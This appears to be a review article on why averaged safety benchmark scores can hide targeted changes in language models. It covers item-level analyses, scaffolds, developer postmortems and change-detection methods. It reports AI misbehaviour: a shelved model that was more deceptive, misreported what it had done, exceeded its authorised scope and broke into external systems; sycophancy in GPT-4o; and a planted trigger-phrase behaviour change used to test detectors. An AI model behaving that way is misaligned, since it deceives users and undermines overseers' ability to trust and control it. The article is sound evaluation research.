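| WildJailbreak | Attempts to get round safeguards, and harmless requests | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Unsafe requests, and safe ones that models may refuse | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Reliance on social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
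| WMDP | Lack of dangerous knowledge | 0.89 | 0.21 |

BBQ scores correlate closely with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. To answer BBQ's questions, a model must keep track of who did what in a short passage, so it can fail by misreading as well as by stereotyping. WMDP scores correlate negatively with reasoning, because a model passes by failing to supply dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A developer who improved a model's reasoning might therefore see its BBQ score rise and its WMDP score fall. The average of the two could rise, fall or stay the same without any change in the model's tendency to do harm.

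These correlations describe differences between models and don't show what happens when someone changes one model. BBQ may track reasoning because the models differed much more in reasoning than in bias. Fine-tuning that taught a model to rely on stereotypes could still lower its BBQ score sharply. Ai2's result is a good reason not to read a low BBQ score as proof of bias, but it doesn't show that BBQ would fail to detect the effect of an intervention against bias. The traits identified also depend on which benchmarks are included. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no reasoning benchmarks, so they could not directly identify a reasoning trait. All of Ai2's models date from March 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may differ in other ways.

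### One benchmark, several behaviours

Even a single benchmark can combine behaviours that change separately. HELM Safety, a public evaluation from Stanford, averages five benchmarks into one number. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined the four that concern refusing harmful requests, using results from 81 models. The average pass rate on three of them was between 92% and 94%, so these benchmarks could hardly distinguish the models. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, varied enough for an item-by-item analysis.

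With two items removed, HarmBench contains 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests for copyrighted text. To test whether one trait could explain the results, Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. The best single-trait model gave the true outcomes a typical probability of about 72% (converted from a log-loss of 0.322), compared with about 77% (from 0.258) for a model with a separate trait for each kind of request. This advantage was consistent across all five random splits of the data.

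The copyright items differed most from the others. The trait they measure correlated at 0.45 with the trait for direct requests and at 0.60 with the trait for requests in context, while those two correlated with each other at 0.79. Ai2 likewise found the copyright items much less closely related to safety than the rest of HarmBench. Stewart and colleagues suggest that a model's ability to reproduce a text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, not on its tendency to decline harmful requests. When they removed the copyright items, two traits still predicted better than one, but by a smaller margin.

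Copyright items make up a quarter of HarmBench. A model that went from failing all of them to passing all of them would gain 25 points on the benchmark, and 5 points on an equally weighted average of five benchmarks, even if its willingness to help with a cyberattack did not change. Conversely, if a new version refused such help but reproduced more song lyrics, its score might not rise.

A combined score can also distort comparisons between companies. Stewart and colleagues matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models of similar overall strength on HarmBench and found 13 items on which the two groups still differed. When they matched the models separately on direct requests, requests in context and copyright, only one such item remained. Mixing different behaviours in one score could have produced the other 12. But Stewart and colleagues point out that the narrower matching is based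 on the same items, so it might also have hidden real differences between the companies.

### Matched models and hidden changes

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for pairs of models with nearly identical traits. A 40-item test could not separate 41 of the 8,911 pairs on any of the eight benchmarks. In 24 of these 41, both models came from the same company, often as successive versions or different sizes. Across the 41 pairs, the two models still had different results on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total.

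Part of this disagreement is noise. When the researchers queried the same models again, the median share of results that changed was 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, but 25% on TruthfulQA, where a small difference in wording can push an answer across the judge's cut-off. If the other six benchmarks were as stable as Do-Not-Answer, roughly 320 of a typical model's results would change between runs. That is more than the 284 items on which the closest pair in the study differed, but far fewer than the 1,052. A longer test would probably separate some of the 41 pairs, since 40 items give only a rough estimate of a trait.

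They also tested the sensitivity of the trait estimate directly by planting a targeted change. They gave a model a hidden instruction saying that it was under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied either to all the HarmBench items in the experiment, only to the model's weakest harm category, or only to prompts with a trigger phrase. The model's estimated trait rose by a median of 1.69 units when the instruction applied to every item, but by only 0.24 to 0.35 when it applied to some of them.

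To find the narrower changes, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calculated a "person-fit" statistic, which measures how well a model's passes and failures match its estimated trait. It is improbable for a model to refuse the requests that most models find hard to refuse yet comply with ones that most models refuse, even when its total score looks ordinary. They set the threshold to flag 10% of unaltered models.

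| Where the model was more cautious | Runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 28 of 31 |
| Prompts with the trigger phrase only | 29 of 30 |
| Every item | 11 of 31 |

Person-fit analysis caught nearly all the changes that barely moved the trait estimate. It requires only item parameters estimated from other models, not earlier results from the same model. But it missed most of the changes that affected every item, because a model that is more cautious throughout looks like an ordinary model with a higher trait level. Comparing the trait estimate with the model's earlier one caught 84% of those changes. Instructions in the prompt are a crude way to change behaviour, and changes made by training might be harder to detect.

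Stored answers can also reveal changes to a hosted model that customers can reach only through an API. Two months after the first test, one such model had different results on 33.6% of the TruthfulQA items, although repeated sampling suggested that chance would change only 2.0%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that the model offered under that name now behaved differently. This conclusion depends heavily on the 2.0% estimate, since the median model's results varied between repeated runs on 25% of TruthfulQA items. Stronger evidence for the method comes from their identification test, in which they queried 16 hosted models again on 500 items each and compared the results with stored ones. Two of the entries seemed to be the same model under different names, and the method correctly matched 13 of the 14 distinct identities.

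### Scaffolds that make no difference on average

A scaffold is a program that calls a model several times or gives it tools. *Safety Under Scaffolding* compares six models, each questioned directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. The multi-agent scaffold adds a critic, which is the same model instructed to look for unsafe, biased or false content. Map-reduce splits the question into parts, has the model answer them separately and combines the answers.

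The study collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the researcher had requested Gemini 3 Pro. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the share of safe answers fell by 0.8 percentage points with ReAct, 0.8 with the multi-agent scaffold and 7.3 with map-reduce. The first two results are within the preset margin of ±2 points.

The multi-agent scaffold's average score changed little because gains on other benchmarks offset most of a loss on BBQ. Its score rose by 4.1 points on TruthfulQA and by 2.1 on a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, but fell by about 7.5 points on BBQ. Half of the BBQ passages don't contain the answer, so the right response is that it is unknown. Accuracy on these rose from 96.8% to 98.6%, but accuracy on the passages that do contain the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic may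 have made the models reluctant to name anyone, even when the passage identified who was responsible.

Models also differed from each other. The table shows the percentage of answers to the sycophancy questions that did not just follow the user's opinion. It leaves out Gemini because of the version mix-up.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
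| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 |

Map-reduce changed the average score by 0.4 points, but Opus's score fell by 16.8 and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. ReAct changed the average by 0.3 points and met the equivalence margin on this benchmark, but DeepSeek's score rose by 6.8. Of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark, only four were equivalent within two points, even after averaging over models.

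In the pooled result, adding ReAct or a critic changed the share of safe answers by less than two points on average across these six models and this mix of benchmarks. This helps answer whether such scaffolds make models much less safe in general. It doesn't show that a critic leaves bias and truthfulness unchanged, or that a company can put its own model into a scaffold without retesting it.

Even the 7.3-point fall with map-reduce is hard to interpret, because it came partly from the scaffold changing the questions. Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and the scaffold often dropped the answer options when it split a question into parts. On 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4.

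*Safety Under Scaffolding* also estimates the reliability of a composite of the four benchmarks, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The estimate is 0.25, but with so few models and benchmarks, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88, so the composite could be worthless or very good. The study reasonably concludes that the composite shouldn't decide whether a company releases a model.

### Which answers count, and how much

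The remaining benchmark in the scaffolding study combines prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench. A model should answer 375 of them and refuse the other 125. If a model's refusal rate fell by 10 percentage points on both kinds of prompt, its score would rise by 5 points, because three-quarters of the prompts should be answered. With equal numbers of both kinds, the score would stay the same. Under map-reduce, the average score on this benchmark rose by 8.4 points. GPT-5.2's refusals of harmless requests fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, but Llama 4's refusals of unsafe requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

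It also matters whether a benchmark counts steps or interactions, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) show for AgentHarm-Traj in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*. AgentHarm-Traj tests guards, which are models that decide whether an AI agent's next step is safe. It has 731 steps from 197 interactions. The 72 harmful interactions average 7.3 steps and the 125 harmless ones only 1.6, so most of the steps come from harmful interactions although most interactions are harmless.

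A common score for guards is F1, which combines correct and incorrect alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of unsafe steps that the guard flags, $FP$ the number of safe steps that it flags by mistake, and $FN$ the number of unsafe steps that it misses. Demirkiran and Ernstberger recalculated the scores of a guard called TS-Guard with two sets of weights.

| | Every step counts equally | Every interaction counts equally |
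|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.902 | 0.719 |
| Accuracy | 0.848 | 0.724 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.754 | 0.776 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of unsafe and safe steps that the guard labels correctly. Balanced and ordinary accuracy together imply that, with every step counted equally, the guard flagged about 97% of the unsafe steps and about 46% of the safe ones. With every interaction counted equally, the figures are about 97% and 42%. These rates are nearly the same under both weightings, and F1 falls under the second because false alarms count for more.

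A guard that flags every step would have an F1 of 0.836 with equal weights for steps and about 0.54 with equal weights for interactions. TS-Guard's advantage over this useless guard is larger with equal weights for interactions, so its lower F1 is not a sign that it does worse than its rivals.

The choice of weights also affects how much F1 changes when a guard improves. If retraining halved TS-Guard's false alarms and changed nothing else, F1 would rise by about 0.04 with every step weighted equally, and by about 0.11 with every interaction weighted equally. Weighting steps equally may suit a developer who wants to know how often the guard interrupts an agent's work, while weighting interactions equally is better for estimating how many users' tasks it affects. Readers therefore need to know which weights produced the score.

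### What averages do well

Splitting a score into slices makes each estimate noisier and raises the risk of false alarms. Suppose a safety test has 1,000 prompts, and a model answers 70% of them safely. The standard error of the overall rate is 1.4 points. If the evaluator splits the test into 20 slices of 50 prompts, the standard error for each slice is 6.5 points. If nothing had changed and the slices were independent, testing all 20 for a change at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. An evaluator who doesn't correct for the number of tests may therefore report damage that didn't happen.

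Averages are also better for changes that affect everything, such as the instruction to be cautious on every item, which person-fit mostly missed.

A judge's mistakes can partly cancel in an average. *Safety Under Scaffolding* checked its labels by having GPT-5.2 mark a sample of 198 answers again, and GPT-5.2 disagreed with 19 of the labels. Some disagreements offset others, so the share of answers labelled safe differed by only 4.5 points. That is still more than twice the study's margin for equivalence, so the choice of judge can affect the average.

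A plain average was slightly better than the more elaborate BenchMIRT at ranking models by their results on a random set of unseen questions. BenchMIRT was better at predicting whether a model would pass a particular question, with 79% of its predictions correct, compared with 70% for a method that used only the model's average on the benchmark. Stewart and colleagues accept that a combined score can rank models by overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes, but they object to using the ranking as evidence that one model is safer than another in a particular respect.

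Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used item response theory to choose each question according to the model's earlier answers. This let them estimate the scores on several benchmarks from about ten items, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. A developer could run such a test after every round of training. However, the method chooses items that separate the models already tested, and the researchers had to discard any item on which all models had the same result. An item that every current model passes does not help rank them, but it may be the only one that would reveal a new failure after an intervention.

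## What developers' own accounts of deployed models show

When an update to a widely used model goes wrong, the developer sometimes publishes an account of which tests it ran beforehand and what they showed. Most of these accounts concern unintended side effects, so the scores that failed to detect them were mainly serving as preservation scores, which check that an update leaves other behaviour unchanged.

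### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them added a reward signal (a score the model is trained to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

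OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before the release. An A/B test gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old version.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and high-stakes questions such as those about suicide | Not stated, but the release implies a pass |
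| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |

None of the release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Researchers at OpenAI were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the assistant, but the company had not yet made that work part of its release process. It went ahead with the release because the scores were good, despite the unease of a few testers. It changed its mind after monitoring usage and feedback for two days. On Sunday night it changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

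Dilution is probably not the main explanation, because a model can be sycophantic in almost any conversation. The A/B test measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like agreement, so sycophancy may have raised the score. If it did, a larger test would have given the same misleading result with more confidence. OpenAI had also trained the model on thumbs ratings, so good ratings in the test were weak evidence that the answers had improved in any other way.

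Testing each change separately can also miss their combined effect. Suppose an evaluation can usually detect a three-point rise in sycophancy, and three changes each cause a two-point rise. Each change would probably pass by itself, but together they would add six points. OpenAI doesn't say whether its changes added up like this or interacted in some other way.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence against the model is qualitative. The testers' unease was justified this time, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so it's hard to know how much weight such warnings deserve.

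### Faults that affected some of the answers

In August and early September 2025, three technical faults made some answers from Claude, Anthropic's assistant, worse. The faults were in the systems that run Claude, not in what the model had learned. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

- A routing fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs.
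- A configuration error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in answers to English questions.
- A software bug sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and releases each change to a small group first. These checks did not detect the faults. Users began to complain in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

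The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, so an average over all requests could have hidden even a large loss of accuracy on the affected ones. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change at Anthropic sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Another reason the faults were missed, according to Anthropic, is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A benchmark that checks only the final answer would give full marks to a correct solution with a stray Thai word in the middle, although any reader would notice it. Anthropic also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

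Where a test runs also matters, because a test that reaches only correctly configured servers can't detect a routing fault, however many prompts it contains. On Google's cloud service, the fault affected fewer than four requests per million, so a customer testing Claude there would have had almost no chance of finding it.

The fault looks more serious if one counts users instead of requests. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one error after 45 requests. But follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users received many poor answers while others noticed nothing, a difference that an average over requests can't show.

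Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken systems. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

Seven months later, Anthropic again learned of a decline from its users. LeadDev lists three causes, all in Claude Code. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to make replies faster. From 26 March, a bug made the model repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning during a session. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. This reduced coding quality, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later.

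In its April 2026 account, Anthropic explains that each change affected a different slice of traffic at a different time, so the combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use of Claude Code reproduced the problems at first. This isn't a fair test of the 2025 measures, because Anthropic designed those after server faults, whereas two of the causes in 2026 were deliberate changes to Claude Code's settings and instructions.

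### Counting a single habit

A narrow measure can be as simple as a word count. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, a safety researcher asked for the words "goblin" and "gremlin" to be included in an analysis of ChatGPT's verbal habits. Mentions of goblins had risen by 175% and mentions of gremlins by 52%, according to Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings*. An accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal this habit, because an answer can mention a goblin and still be correct.

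Breaking down the count of goblin mentions by setting helped locate the cause. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. Responses with that personality therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as responses without it. A reward signal used to train the personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures, and further training spread the habit to other settings.

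OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and the share of GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers with these words fell, so counting the words did detect the effect of a real intervention. The share rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had the personality but had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. However, few behaviours that matter for safety are this easy to count, and sycophancy, for example, could not be identified reliably from a list of words.

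Averages can also hide changes that affect only the heaviest use. Xu and Wu cite a July 2026 statement by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI about the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol. He said the team had focused on average and median usage and missed cases of much higher usage. The statement concerned usage limits, not safety. In Xu and Wu's own measurements on IFBench, which they used to test instruction following, the median number of tokens per request was 13% higher with Sol than with GPT-5.5, but the mean was 36% higher and the 95th percentile 68% higher.

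### Rare conversations about distress

OpenAI has also published results for an update with a specific safety aim. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. The table summarises the results from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). "Compliant" answers are those that meet OpenAI's written standards for these conversations. The falls on difficult cases can be calculated from the compliance rates above them.

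| | Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users in a week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Compliant on difficult cases, previous GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Compliant on difficult cases, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in non-compliant answers, difficult cases | 89% | 61% | 94% |
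| Fall in non-compliant answers, real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired answers judged by clinicians, against GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

These conversations are so rare that an average over all messages would hide changes in how the model handles them. OpenAI therefore used a separate test for each area, with more than 1,000 conversations likely to elicit poor answers. The cases are difficult enough that even the updated model doesn't get a perfect score, which leaves room to measure further improvement.

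OpenAI acknowledges that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use. The relative improvements don't reliably match those in real use either. For psychosis and mania, non-compliant answers fell by 89% on the difficult cases but by 65% in real use. For suicide and self-harm, the two figures were close, but the real-use figure also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI introduced.

The choice of difficult cases may have exaggerated the improvement. If OpenAI picked conversations because the previous GPT-5 had failed on them, another model of the same overall quality would probably do better on them, since it would tend to fail on different conversations. OpenAI doesn't say which model's failures guided the choice.

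OpenAI also used the same written standards to train the model and to grade it. Psychiatrists and psychologists provided a partly independent check by rating more than 1,800 answers. They also found fewer undesired answers, but they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, so their percentages aren't comparable with the others. Agreement between clinicians ranged from 71% to 77%. Together, the three kinds of evidence strongly suggest that the update worked. How well it worked is much less certain, with estimates from 39% to 94%.

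OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported rate of a rare event. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, a classifier that finds 90% of these messages but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 90 messages in a million correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. Such messages would then seem about 11 times as common as they are. If a better classifier halved the false alarms, the apparent rate would fall by nearly half without any change in the users.

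The relative falls in poor answers are less sensitive to wrongly flagged conversations. If both models handle these conversations well, including them lowers both rates of poor answers by the same proportion, so the percentage fall does not change. This holds only if OpenAI uses the same classifier before and after the update. OpenAI cautions that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its methods are still changing.

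OpenAI gives no figures for ordinary conversations, so readers can't tell whether the updated model also offers crisis advice to people who don't need it. OpenAI did check for side effects when it later tested safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, answers with and without the summaries were broadly comparable, and users had no meaningful preference for either. User preference suits this check better than it suited detecting sycophancy, but it could still miss side effects that users don't notice or mind.

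OpenAI has also added tests for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard set it runs before new releases.

### A release stopped after alignment tests

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways, such as being less lazy. It fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it told users about the work it had done, as the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reports.

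The *Wall Street Journal* had broken the story earlier that day. According to CNA's summary of the report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and at times failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Jain told the *Journal* that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The *Wall Street Journal* didn't identify them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

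OpenAI's documents on the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, suggest what the two evaluations may have been. A safety overview describes a new suite of alignment evaluations that test whether a model respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope. The system card also mentions a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. The concerns about GPT-6.1 overlap with the subjects of the suite, but no published account confirms that the two evaluations came from it.

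A combined score might have hidden the problem, because the model's gains could have offset its losses. The gains and losses may be related, since a model that is more persistent at a task has more opportunities to exceed its permissions. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Jain spoke of a trade-off in "anything regarding safety and alignment".

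The case shows that narrow tests can detect a problem before release and help stop the release of a model that is better in other respects. But the published accounts give no scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the differences were or whether more general safety scores had also fallen. The decision followed a summer in which OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained access to an Australian health database, so the company may have been more willing to act on a bad result than it would have been a year earlier.

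### What outsiders can't check

Companies write these accounts after the event and have an interest in how readers see it. InfoQ (2026) reports that users found a gap in Anthropic's account of the Claude Code problems. They said the tool passes tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than people expect, and that this is visible only in detailed logs. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) compares OpenAI's statements about sycophancy with its actions, but it relies on publicly reported information, which doesn't allow anyone outside the company to check the internal scores.

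Published cases are also an unrepresentative sample of model updates. Companies tend to explain failures that many users have noticed, and rarely write about updates whose scores were accurate. Changes that neither tests nor users detected don't appear. These accounts therefore can't show how often aggregate scores miss a change in behaviour.

It is also seldom known what a narrower test would have shown at the time. A sycophancy test in April 2025 might have shown a clear problem, or only a small rise that OpenAI would have dismissed as noise. The company could settle much of this by running its newer sycophancy evaluations on the withdrawn version of GPT-4o and the one before it, but its May 2025 account includes no such results.

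## Measurement designs that register a targeted change

A developer who suspects that an average score hides a change can look for it in several other ways. Some methods require a clear idea of which behaviour may have changed. Others can find changes that nobody predicted, but they usually show less clearly what changed or whether it matters.

### Slices on, near and far from the target

The company with the drug-advice problem needs a third slice of prompts on unrelated subjects, in addition to the slices of drug requests and legitimate questions about medicines, to reveal general damage. A large change shows up on a few dozen prompts, so running the slices takes little compute, but someone has to write the prompts and check the judge's labels.

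The company should choose prompts by what the user asks. If it chooses them because the old assistant failed on them, as OpenAI may have done with its difficult conversations, it will exaggerate any improvement. Suppose 100 drug requests each draw a harmful answer half the time, and the company keeps only the 50 or so that drew one on the first run. On a second run, the same assistant would give harmful answers to about 25 of those 50, so the rate of harmful answers would seem to have halved.

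In live experiments, the counterpart of a slice is triggered analysis, the comparison of affected users described earlier. The matching users in the control group are hard to identify because they never see the new feature. Deng and colleagues developed an estimator that needs this information only for the group with the feature, and found that it could be as precise as having the information for both groups. A company testing a new filter can more easily run it silently on the control group's messages and record when it would have acted. Retraining has no such trigger, so a classifier would have to pick out the relevant conversations.

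Analysts must also decide how much of a triggered user's activity to count. According to *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments*, they more commonly count everything the user does during the analysis period, because the effect may outlast the session in which it began. For a chat assistant, this means judging the rest of the conversation as well as the refusal, because a user who is refused once may rephrase the request and succeed.

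*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) concludes that including unaffected users could help an experiment that still lacks statistical power if their responses vary little, but reduces power further if their responses vary a lot.

Companies that release several changes at once may also need slices for combinations of changes. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (2026) simulates overlapping experiments in which two changes are harmful in combination. Analysing each change separately hid the harm because the average included users affected by only one change, but estimating effects separately for each group of users revealed it. If a company introduced a drug filter and a friendlier tone together, it would need enough conversations affected by both to measure their combined effect, and such conversations may be scarce.

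### Testing whether two sets of outputs differ

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of outputs could plausibly have come from the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents one for API customers who want to know whether the provider has altered the model.

They collect several answers to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model and from the API, then calculate the MMD between the two sets. Their kernel compares two answers to the same prompt, $y$ and $y'$, by counting the positions at which they have the same token:

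$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

where $L$ is the maximum length. Reassigning the answers to the two sets at random, as Xu and Wu did with theirs, shows how large an MMD chance alone could produce.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with ten answers of at most 50 tokens to each. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of compressed and watermarked models. It had much less power to distinguish 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. They then audited 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

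The test also had more than 50% power to detect fine-tuning on a subject unrelated to its prompts. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B for one pass through a set of programming examples, then tested its continuations of Wikipedia passages. Full fine-tuning therefore seems to shift a model's output slightly on almost every prompt. A filter that acts only on drug requests would not change the Wikipedia continuations, so collecting more of them would not help the test detect it.

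A positive result doesn't show whether the model has become better or worse. On HumanEval programming problems, differences in MMD explained only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences ($R^2 = 0.392$). In several cases both versions solved very few problems but failed in different ways, so the MMD was large and the difference in accuracy was small.

Later tests need fewer queries or address more evasive providers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a provider that sends only some prompts to a substitute model, which makes the substitution harder to detect. According to *DiFR* (2025), this test takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a local reference copy, then ranks the API's answer among the reference answers using the reference model's probabilities. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread.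 The tester needs access to the reference model's internal scores, but not the API's.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature near zero, the model normally returns the same token every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model returns only one of them. To find such prompts, the researchers send each candidate prompt three times and keep those that produce more than one answer, which took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial APIs they tested. They report detection at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier black-box methods, and they applied their method to 131 endpoints.

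Such sensitivity is useful for checking that customers are reaching the model the developer tested. It might reveal a fault like Anthropic's misrouted requests, if the tester's own requests reached the faulty servers often enough. It is less useful just after retraining, when the developer already knows that the model changed. To learn about the targeted behaviour, the developer would have to run the test on the target slice and then read the answers.

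### Searching for unexpected side effects

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automate the reading. Their method describes differences between an original and an altered model in ordinary language:

1. Group a large collection of prompts by subject, and have both models answer the same prompts with the same settings.
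2. Set some prompts in each group aside. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers to the others, and have it propose a difference between the two models.
3. Give a language model the proposed difference and one answer to a held-out prompt, without revealing which model wrote it. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model or the other.
4. Test whether these scores separate the two models, and correct for the number of proposals so that at most about 5% of the accepted ones should be false alarms.
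5. Merge overlapping proposals and summarise the recurring themes.

They use AUC to report how well each proposal separates the models. AUC is the probability that an answer from one model scores higher than an answer from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

As a check, Pope and colleagues gave a small Gemini model hidden instructions to adopt each of 36 personas, such as holding a particular opinion. In every run, at least one accepted proposal from an unrelated group of prompts matched the planted persona, and on average 65% of the unrelated groups produced a match. These changes were fairly easy to find because the personas were chosen to show clearly in open-ended text. A habit confined to 1% of prompts would be a much harder test.

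They then examined three Llama models with real interventions: one trained on another model's reasoning, one in which they had edited ten facts, and one that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many proposals passed the held-out test, averaged over three runs.

| Intervention | Persona prompts (135 proposals) | BOLD prompts (50) | TruthfulQA prompts (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
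| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

The edited model is the best argument for this kind of search. Its probabilities of answering "yes" or "no" to the Persona questions had hardly moved, so the standard score showed almost no change, but its longer answers often drifted to the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One of the ten edits concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital, which suggests that the edits had affected unrelated answers. According to the summary, the edited model was also more willing to justify harm or deception. A dedicated test would be needed to confirm this, because Pope and colleagues validate the individual proposals statistically but not the themes.

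Detecting the change in the unlearned model depended on the prompts. The Persona prompts revealed no difference. On BOLD, where models continue sentences about people and other subjects, the unlearned model's answers were vaguer and less accurate. The effect on BOLD was mild, with an average AUC of only 0.59.

Generating and validating the 200 proposals for one intervention costs around $18, or about $0.09 per proposal. An accepted proposal may not be accurate in every detail, because it can combine several differences when only one of them separates the models. The method is based on typical answers, and Pope and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss rare failures.

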